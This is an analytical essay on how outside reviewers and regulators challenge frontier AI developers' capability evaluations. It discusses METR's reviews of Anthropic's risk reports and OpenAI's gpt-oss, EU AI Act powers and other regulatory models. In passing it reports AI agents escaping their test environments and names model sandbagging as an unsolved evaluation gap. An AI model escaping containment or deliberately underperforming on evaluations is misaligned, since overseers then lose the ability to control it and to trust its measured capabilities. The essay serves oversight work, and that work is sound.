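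The early list seems a particularly good idea, since it gave Anthropic over a month to answer specific points before METR finished its review. METR wrote it in only 19 days, so a reviewer working before a release could probably produce something similar within the 20 business days the Code of Practice suggests, even if a polished review had to come later.

METR removed two objections from the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the problems they raised. Anthropic would make clear that one person hadn't answered the question directly, and would add the word "modest". The first correction dealt with METR's only objection about adequacy of information, so the grade for adequacy improved to "sufficient". Seven of the nine original objections remained, four of them significant.

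Both corrections required only small wording changes. The answer options, the one-sided follow-up and the gap in the argument about acceleration were harder to fix, because Anthropic would have needed new data or a new argument. Counting resolved objections can therefore overstate progress, since developers will naturally fix the easy ones first. METR recommended that readers use the original version, which at least lets them see what Anthropic had to change.

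### A false conclusion and an unsupported one

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. The distinction matters because METR relied heavily on evidence that became available after the model's release, including its own evaluations. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

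Some invented numbers show how much later evidence can change. Suppose that after reading the report, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can automate such research. If it could, there would be a 70% chance of a credible public report within a few months. After months without one, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3.2%

The reviewer has good reason to be less worried, even though the developer's report has not improved. The 70% may also be too high for AI research, because a company that had automated its own research might want to keep that secret.

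Before release, METR couldn't have used the months of public experience. It acknowledges that it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the evidence in the original report. It would have requested much more information, and would have graded some of the objections as critical if Anthropic hadn't provided enough. The same review before release might therefore have found that the rule-out claim was unsupported and that Anthropic shouldn't yet rely on it.

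That would not have meant that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. A conclusion that a model is below a threshold is false if the model is above it, and unsupported if the evidence doesn't show which side the model is on. Better evidence can justify an unsupported conclusion but not a false one. Reviewers exaggerate when they treat an unsupported conclusion as false, and developers make the opposite mistake when they treat a conclusion as supported because no one has proved it false.

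The distinction matters even though the model turned out not to have the dangerous ability, because a good outcome doesn't show that the original evidence was good enough. Suppose ten developers each release a model based on an unsupported claim that has a 10% chance of being false. On average, nine of the claims will turn out to be true, but if the cases are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be false (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

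METR's severity grades have a related weakness. METR grades an objection by whether it affects the report's key conclusion, which METR had other reasons to accept. The flaw in the answer options would be equally bad before and after release, but METR could reasonably call it significant in May and might have called it critical in January. A reader who saw only that METR found no critical issues could easily think the report was stronger than METR did.

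Giving two grades would be clearer. The reviewer would base the first on the assumption that the developer's report contained all the existing evidence, and the second on everything the reviewer knew. The challenge to the survey's answer options would probably be critical on the first grade and significant on the second. For a decision about release, the reviewer should grade using only the evidence available at the time.

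To choose a grade, a reviewer can assume that the flaw is real and as harmful as it could plausibly be, then check whether the conclusion still holds. If every employee had meant 45% when choosing "under 50%", the survey alone wouldn't support a conclusion of very low risk. The missing word "modest" would make little difference even on an unfavourable reading. The reviewer should write this reasoning next to the grade, because otherwise a developer who disagrees can dispute only the grade itself.

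### A vague objection rewritten

Suppose a reviewer with the same access as METR had written, "The staff survey was biased, so it can't show that Opus 4.6 is safe." Anthropic could have replied that it took care to be neutral, and the exchange would probably have ended there. The same reviewer could have written this instead:

> Anthropic's February report states that none of the 16 survey participants believed Opus 4.6 meets the threshold. We read the system card, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Five participants first gave an answer other than "under 50%", and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. It did not check whether the other 11 had understood the question. The follow-up could therefore correct mistakes that made the model look capable, but not mistakes that made it look weak. The reported finding depends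 on this follow-up, and Anthropic relies mainly on the survey to rule the capability out. We are sure that the follow-up was one-sided, but we don't know whether it changed any answer that should have stood. Anthropic could put one clearly defined question to all 16 people anonymously and let them give any percentage. If nobody answers above 10%, we will withdraw this objection. If anyone does, Anthropic should publish all the answers and explain why it still considers the risk very low.

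This version contains all seven parts in about 190 words. Anthropic can see from it which result would end the dispute, and it contains no accusation of bad faith or claim that the model is dangerous. The 10% is a judgement, and Anthropic could argue for a different figure before asking the question.

The new question would also solve the problem with the answer options. It would not show whether employees are good judges of what models can do, so METR's objection about that would remain. METR considered the one-sided follow-up a minor issue. A reviewer could accept that grade and still ask for the new survey, since it would take 16 people a few minutes each.

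### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A mistake about the threshold would therefore matter even if the risk of catastrophe were low, because Anthropic might take these precautions too late.

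The August report partly addressed two of METR's earlier points. METR had objected in May that ruling out full automation didn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, and had recommended measures that would give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time. The report made a direct claim about acceleration and used leading indicators to assess it. METR's criticism may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research.

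In February, Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions partly because its tests had become too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated again, and that the company kept the risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction. In a separate study of acceleration, quoted by thezvi, METR still found employees' reports of how much AI helps them "challenging to interpret".

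As with the missing survey answer, Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

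The estimate of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement was consistent with it, but the difference is tiny compared with any realistic uncertainty. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true factor was above two would be about 44%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, though perhaps not by enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

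METR doubted that Anthropic had enough support for denying that the July models had crossed the threshold, but it didn't call the denial false. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the acceleration study, which covered the period up to October. She wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed".

The two judgements concern different dates, and Anthropic's models improved in between. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report was already a month out of date when it appeared. METR published its review almost four months after the report's cut-off date. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold. If that analysis gave a best estimate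 without a range of uncertainty, it would not answer METR's objection about the August wording.

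## Asking for further tests and judging the reply

METR told Anthropic what was wrong with its staff survey and how to improve it. But some reviewers can see that a test is faulty without knowing how to build a better one, and a developer with two weeks left before a release may have little use for an objection without a solution.

### Whether the reviewer must propose a remedy

Proposing a remedy makes reviewers think about what is feasible and lets the developer start work at once. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend remedies for the problems they find.

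But a developer shouldn't refuse to answer a challenge just because it doesn't propose a remedy. In the invented cyber evaluation, the reviewer could show from the logs that the software cut off output, but only the developer's engineers would know what else a change might break. Some of the most worrying gaps, such as possible sandbagging, also have no known remedy. If every challenge needed one, a developer could dismiss these gaps because they are hard to resolve. A reviewer who designs the replacement test may also have to judge it later.

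If the reviewer proposes a specific remedy, the developer can also follow it exactly and leave the flaw in place. It is usually better for the reviewer to say what the developer needs to show and leave the method open. For example, the reviewer could ask the developer to show that the missing lines made no difference in the 10 failed break-ins, and the developer could choose between reading the logs and running the test again. If the reviewer knows of no evidence that would settle the matter, the challenge can still stand, but the developer should claim less confidence instead of running another test.

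### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. OpenAI can't take such a model back or add safeguards to it after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking to find out whether an attacker could raise it to High capability. In biology, High means that a model can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

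OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such experiments. The reviewers got an early draft of the paper, details of the data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

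OpenAI limited what they could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern elicitation or additional evaluations, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with obtainable data. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the results on ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory procedures | Corrected the test, reran all the models and built a similar new test |
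| Prepare the model better for tasks like those in ProtocolQA | Added relevant material |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing | Published some curves |
| State what resources the assumed attacker has | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for High capability and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria |

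OpenAI's earlier model o3 was close to the High capability threshold and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. METR paid so much attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of the four on which o3 hadn't beaten them.

OpenAI and METR count the adopted recommendations differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. METR takes the card to mean that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table shows eight, five of them urgent. The ninth is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partially addressed.

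The totals for urgent recommendations are harder to reconcile. If no two reviewers had made the same recommendation, SecureBio and Kang would have made only five between them, so there could have been at most 11 urgent ones. Perhaps some recommendations overlapped and the reviewers disagreed about how urgent they were.

OpenAI gives reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

- *Let the model make several attempts and choose the best, on every test.* OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected little from repeating everything.
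- *Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.* OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests didn't, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
- *Measure how far gpt-oss could fill in where closed models refuse to answer.* OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of these harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little.

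The card gives no reasons for the other eight recommendations that OpenAI didn't adopt, although METR says that OpenAI explained its decisions to METR.

### What the added tests changed

The new tests didn't change OpenAI's conclusion that even the fine-tuned model was below the High capability threshold. ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' ability, so correcting it made the conclusion look better supported. On the corrected version, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

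The new test, TroubleshootingBench, uses laboratory procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that aren't available online. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and every model scored below it. OpenAI also tried stronger methods on the hacking tests, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points.

The review made the conclusion less dependent on a single test. The fine-tuned model did well against at least one expert baseline on OpenAI's other biology tests, so the claim that it was below High seems to rest largely on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. TroubleshootingBench removes the worry that the model had seen the answers online. But both tests measure how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures, and a model might help a beginner in other ways.

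### Weighing the 14-day rule

The rule led to requests that OpenAI could act on, and METR thinks OpenAI at least partially addressed all six of METR's urgent requests. Without a limit, the reviewers might have spent their time designing studies that nobody would run before the release.

However, the time needed to close a gap has little to do with how serious the gap is. Under this rule, nobody could have asked for a study like the eight-week trial with beginners, even though High capability in biology is about helping beginners. The rule also left out safeguards. METR made one low-priority suggestion about them because an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed it, but OpenAI didn't adopt the suggestion.

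A short deadline is especially hard to defend for an open-weight model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can finish a slow test after release and tighten the safeguards if the result is bad. If a test of gpt-oss had produced a bad result in October, OpenAI could not have recalled the weights it had already released.

A developer can reasonably limit the work it will do before a release, but it shouldn't limit which gaps reviewers may record. Gaps that would take too long to close could go on a second list, which the developer publishes as limits on its conclusion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for licensed outside evaluators. Each finding would name whatever the evaluators left out and explain how this limits the conclusion. The proposal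 would also let evaluators report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

Wallace and colleagues warn that they may not have brought out the model's full ability, partly because their training data was small and incomplete and their tools were simple. But the model card describes the biology tests as taking place under "maximum elicitation conditions". Someone who read only the card could easily think the biology scores show the most the model can do, which the paper doesn't claim. The card does state that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, and a similar sentence next to the biology results would have helped.

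Disclosing a gap in testing isn't enough if the gap could plausibly overturn the conclusion. "The model can't meaningfully help beginners, but we haven't tested it with beginners" may still be a reasonable claim if other evidence is strong. If that evidence is weak, the caveat cancels the claim, and the developer should withdraw it.

### Judging the reply

A developer that answers with *new evidence* should show that the new test avoids the old flaw and is good enough to support the conclusion. TroubleshootingBench, for example, avoids leaked answers, but Wallace and colleagues scored the models on only 52 questions. A model that got 30% of them right would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 42% (0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 52)), which includes the experts' score of 36.4%. A reviewer could accept that the developer had dealt with the leak and still ask for more questions.

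The developer may instead make a *narrower claim*, which is an honest reply if the new claim still supports the release. When METR asked what resources OpenAI's imagined attacker had, OpenAI described someone with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. This made the claim easier to check. But METR points out that it wasn't asked about actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Such a company can also download gpt-oss, so OpenAI needed some other reason to think that this route was safe.

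A developer can answer a challenge by *adding safeguards*, without settling whether the challenge was right. The reviewer should then ask whether the safeguards would be good enough if the model were above the threshold. The developer should keep them in place until the doubt is resolved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which restrictions resulting from an audit normally stay in force while the audited staff appeal. Adding safeguards is of little use for an open-weight model, since users can often remove them.

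Sometimes a developer admits the gap and *accepts the remaining risk*. A reviewer can ask how large the developer thinks the risk is, who accepted it, and what would make them reconsider. Wallace and colleagues concede that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, but they consider this acceptable, partly because other open models already did about as well on most of the tests. They also warn that a series of such releases could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level without a clear jump. Five releases that each raise the best open score by three points raise it by 15, so a reviewer should ask about the total increase as well as the latest one.

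A *reasoned rejection* should give a reason that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's point about closed models meets this standard because anyone with access to those models can count the refusals. OpenAI's reason for not allowing several attempts on every test is weaker because it rests on an expectation. The paper supports that expectation with small gains in hacking and none on one biology test, but it also cites earlier work in which more elaborate tools helped.

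OpenAI's reason for keeping ProtocolQA is sensible but also convenient, because its models were failing it. The new test gives a reviewer less reason to suspect that OpenAI kept ProtocolQA to hold its models below High, because the models could have passed the new test.

A developer can also answer a different question from the one the reviewer asked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes checking whether a company follows its safety framework from checking whether the framework and its application are adequate. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High and the reasons behind them. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and METR acknowledges that the framework allows this. The reply addresses whether OpenAI followed its framework, but it doesn't provide the criteria or reasons METR asked for.

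METR raised the point again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for them, or how it had registered them. The thresholds may be good, but outsiders can't check them, so METR was right not to count the request as fully met. Readers also can't trace how OpenAI's position developed, because METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft on this point and OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, had the comparison removed. METR says the review of its post didn't change its conclusions.

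### When the two sides still disagree

If no regulator is involved, the developer decides. In the gpt-oss case, the recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to its Safety Advisory Group, which also judged that the model was below the High capability threshold. METR could repeat its objection, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to handle disagreements when evaluators work inside a company. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and particularly serious ones would go to a government body if nothing else had worked. The developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report its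 progress, while the evaluators would list the recommendations it had not yet addressed.

A board has the advantage that it didn't design the evaluation. But it may not understand the technical dispute, and it has much the same commercial interest in the release as the staff do.

Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes about findings to a panel of other evaluators that neither side chooses. Companies would pay into a common fund, with part reserved for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. A separate arbitrator would make binding decisions about access to information. Findings would still be "evidence, not verdicts", and someone else would decide whether to release the model. Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the institutions they describe don't exist yet.

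A developer and a reviewer could copy part of this without waiting for new institutions. Before the review starts, they could agree on a third expert who, if they disagreed, would read both sides' arguments and publish an opinion. The developer could still ignore that opinion, but readers could consider it alongside the two parties' own arguments.

Disagreements can also go on for too long. If a developer takes ten business days to answer each challenge and the reviewer takes five to study the answer, three rounds would take nine weeks. Kalkar and colleagues put the average interval between a leading company's releases at about two months, so the company might have a newer model by the time the argument ended.

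If the release has to wait while the reviewer's objections are resolved, a reviewer who keeps finding new ones can cost the developer a lot of money, even if none of them turns out to matter. If the developer can release the model in the meantime, it has little reason to hurry. It can send partial answers until the reviewer, who probably has fewer staff and other models to examine, gives up.

*CrossAudit* (2026), which describes a system for auditing scientific work by AI agents, limits this kind of back-and-forth by sending a disputed finding back to the auditor only once. The auditor either withdraws the finding and records why, or upholds it, in which case the dispute moves to a higher level when the rounds run out. The same limit could work for challenges to evaluations, though the third expert would matter more because reviewers may be reluctant to admit that their own objections were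 wrong.

More rounds are worthwhile when they bring in new information. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed to the two extra visits so that the researchers could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. A sensible limit would restrict repeated arguments but not new evidence. Reviewers would raise every objection they knew of in the first round, and the second would deal only with the developer's replies. Reviewers could still raise new objections based on documents the developer handed over late, because otherwise a developer could hold documents back until the rounds ran out.

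## What a regulator must state before it demands more

A developer can ignore an outside reviewer who finds a serious flaw, but the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores its demands. The EU's AI Act therefore limits what the Commission may demand and sets out what it must state first. The Commission can ask for documents without alleging that anything is wrong. It can demand new safeguards against a large-scale risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious concern.

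### The steps in the AI Act

The Act calls developers *providers*. The Commission mostly acts through its AI Office, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to risks. The table is ordered roughly from requests to restrictions, with fines last because they punish a breach.

| Step | What the authority must state | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
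| Request for information | Legal basis, purpose, information wanted, deadline, possible fines | That it needs the information to check compliance |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The facts and its reasons | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the "systemic risk" class |
| The Commission's own evaluation | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, possible fines, the access it needs | That documents were insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk |
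| Demand for risk mitigation | Exact grounds | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Exact grounds | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Urgent interim ban | Exact grounds | Urgency, and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fine | Preliminary findings | An intentional or negligent breach |

### Asking for information

*Article 91*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, allows the Commission to request the documents that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act, even if it doesn't suspect a breach.

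In the invented cyber evaluation, where the model made 12 break-ins against a threshold of 20, the Commission could ask for the transcripts of the failed attempts to check whether the developer had evaluated the model properly, without having to point to a flaw. The developer could easily refuse a private reviewer who gave only that reason.

The main protection against a regulator looking for faults without a specific concern is that the information it demands must be necessary. That limit is fairly weak when the regulator is judging whether a long evaluation was sound.

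### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

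Suspicion is a low standard, but the first ground requires suspicion of a risk, so a gap in the developer's evidence may not be enough. The truncated output in the cyber evaluation is a good reason to distrust the score of 12. To support an alert, the panel would probably also have to say that the model might have broken into 22 networks if its output had not been truncated, and explain what an attacker could do with such a model. A challenge that shows only that a rule-out claim is unsupported fits better in a compliance check, where the Commission doesn't need to identify a particular danger.

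*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel for an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of its members agree, or 20 of a full panel. But the member in charge of the task must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request is no broader than necessary.

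The panel needs fewer votes to request documents than to raise an alert, but it must justify the request more precisely. This could be a problem if its experts need the documents to find out whether an alert is warranted. They can partly work around this by using published evaluations or holding hearings.

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert or a request for information from the panel. If it wants more detail, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it. The office must give reasons for refusing a request for information, but the regulation doesn't expressly require reasons when the office closes an alert without acting. A panel whose alert fails might never learn whether the office found it wrong, too vague or less urgent than other work.

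### Running its own evaluation

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this if the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. When the Commission requests access to the model, it must state its purpose and reasons.

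In the cyber example, the missing output and the developer's failure to rerun the test would be reason enough for the Commission to demand more, and it wouldn't have to claim that the model was dangerous.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the tools, components and conditions of access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for everything the developer's employees can see. That is more access than METR's team gets at Anthropic. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions.

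The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may count against people who have recently tested frontier models, because they often did so under an agreement with a developer.

A developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The developer therefore has to show far more to remove an expert than the panel does to raise an alert. This standard stops a developer from delaying the evaluation with weak accusations of bias, but it could also protect an expert whose conflict of interest is real but hard to prove.

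### Requiring changes or removing a model

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require mitigation measures if the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard does not require proof that the model is above a capability threshold. For example, if the Commission's rerun produced 19 break-ins against a threshold of 20, with several failures still unexplained, the result could well meet the standard.

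Oddly, the article attaches no such test to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Like every measure under the article, these need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably expect strong evidence before accepting that a recall was necessary, but the wording doesn't specify how strong.

The article lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate the most capable models. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore can't use this power to order a developer to redo a bad evaluation. It could still run the test itself, restrict the model, or seek a fine for breach of Article 55.

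The Commission can also settle the matter without agreeing with the developer on whether the model was above the threshold. If the developer offers safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the developer then breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

### What the developer gets in return

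The Act gives developers some protections taken from EU product law, as the recital reproduced with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) requires authorities to state "the exact grounds" for any measure, tell the company how it can appeal, and hear the company first. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond, but in urgent cases authorities can act without hearing the company first.

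To give "exact grounds", the Commission would have to identify the fault or result that justified the measure, so that the developer and a court could examine it. An order that just called the model under-elicited would not meet this requirement.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential details removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read much of the rest without redactions. This access doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so a developer might have to answer findings prompted by an alert it has never read, unless the findings mention the alert.

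The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal is a risk for the developer as well as the Commission.

These protections take time. Suppose the scientific panel sends an alert on the day a model is released. The AI Office takes two weeks to decide, testers take the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, and the developer gets 10 working days to comment on a proposed measure. These steps add up to eight weeks, not counting the time needed to arrange access, study the results and draft the decision. By then the developer might already have released a successor.

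The quick alternative is an interim ban, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This requires a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A reviewer who hopes to prompt a ban should identify both the harm and the duty the developer appears to have breached, because a frightening test result alone might not be enough.

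### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

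The Commission then became more threatening. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

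By October, Euronews had reported that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which also noted that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. But the Commission may not have opened formal proceedings. On 9 November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were "also possible", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

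Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press.

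The November questions were much more specific than the law required. None of these accounts mentions a formal evaluation, an order, a fine, or a challenge to a particular rule-out claim. It is therefore still unknown how much evidence the Commission will want before it takes those steps. The August questions about outside testing could lead to a challenge to a rule-out claim, for instance if a developer's answer showed that its evaluators had never seen a version of the model without safeguards.

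### Audits and disclosure in the United States

American lawmakers have relied more on audits and disclosure. What an audit would add to the review of an evaluation depends partly on whether the auditor must give reasons, what standard the auditor applies, and what happens after a bad result.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are slow to catch flawed evaluations. A company that releases a model every two months would release six between audits, and the auditor might find a fault in the first model's evaluation ten months after its public release. If the same fault affected all six evaluations, the audit could still keep it out of the seventh, but only if the auditor described the fault. The company couldn't work out what to fix from a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" alone.

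New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If a developer fails to file a required report or makes false statements, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the developer largely writes its own standard, a reviewer could use this law more effectively against a developer that misdescribed its testing than against one that honestly described a poor test.

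As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A body that objected to a model could withdraw its certificate, and the developer would lose that protection even if no regulator acted. But developers could choose which body to use, and might prefer a lenient one. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of auditors and set rules of conduct for them.

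The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so an auditor working under it cannot legally force a developer to respond to a challenge, however good the challenge is. The auditor would have to rely on publicity or on pressure from customers and investors to get a response.

### How the FDA asks for more

American reviewers of medical devices have a more exact model for written challenges. When an application is incomplete, the Food and Drug Administration sends the company a deficiency letter. Its guidance asks reviewers to include four things for each deficiency:

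1. what the company submitted on the point
2. what is wrong or missing
3. why this matters for the decision, normally with a reference to a rule, guidance document or recognised standard
4. what the company should provide, with alternatives where possible

The earlier objection that a test of expert virology questions can't support a claim about beginners would fit this format well. Under the fourth item, the reviewer would let the developer choose whether to run a study with beginners, explain why the expert questions are enough, or narrow the claim.

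Reviewers don't have to state how likely the device is to be unsafe, because the company has to make the case for its product.

Under the guidance's "least burdensome" principle, reviewers should also request only the minimum information needed to settle the question. Their letters separate major deficiencies, which would prevent a favourable decision, from minor ones and from suggestions that needn't delay the decision. A supervisor checks each letter before it goes out. These practices would help address the worry that reviewers of AI models could keep inventing objections, and they don't require much knowledge of AI.

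The reference to a standard is harder to copy for AI. A device reviewer can often cite an accepted test method, for example for whether a material irritates the skin. There are few accepted methods for testing whether a model can help a beginner make a weapon, and none for proving that the model didn't deliberately underperform. If AI reviewers had to cite a standard, they could raise only gaps that somebody had already written down.

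When no rule or standard covers a problem, FDA reviewers identify the specific scientific issue and give the information that supports their position. An AI reviewer could similarly point to another team's higher score on the same tasks, or to a transcript in which a tool failed.

The FDA also has an advantage over the European Commission because, in the most common review of new devices, a company can't sell its device while it prepares its answer. The company has up to 180 days to respond, and the review clock stops in the meantime. An AI developer in Europe doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the public may already be using the model while the two sides argue about the evidence.

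### How nuclear regulators escalate

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can assess a reactor design before anyone builds it. Its assessors raise three kinds of point:

- A *regulatory query* asks for clarification or more information and doesn't imply that anything is wrong.
- A *regulatory observation* identifies a possible shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve.
- A *regulatory issue* identifies a serious shortfall that could stop ONR from accepting the design.

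ONR publishes the observations and issues together with the company's plans for resolving them. Queries can stay informal because they don't allege a fault. For the cyber evaluation, a reviewer might first send a query about how the testing software returns output. If the transcripts then showed missing lines, the reviewer could raise an observation. It would become an issue if the missing lines could explain enough of the model's failures that it might otherwise have crossed the threshold.

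In 2009, British regulators raised a concern that the control and safety systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, were too closely connected, so that one fault might affect both. They didn't have to show that such a fault would happen. The designers eventually added a backup safety system that doesn't depend on computers.

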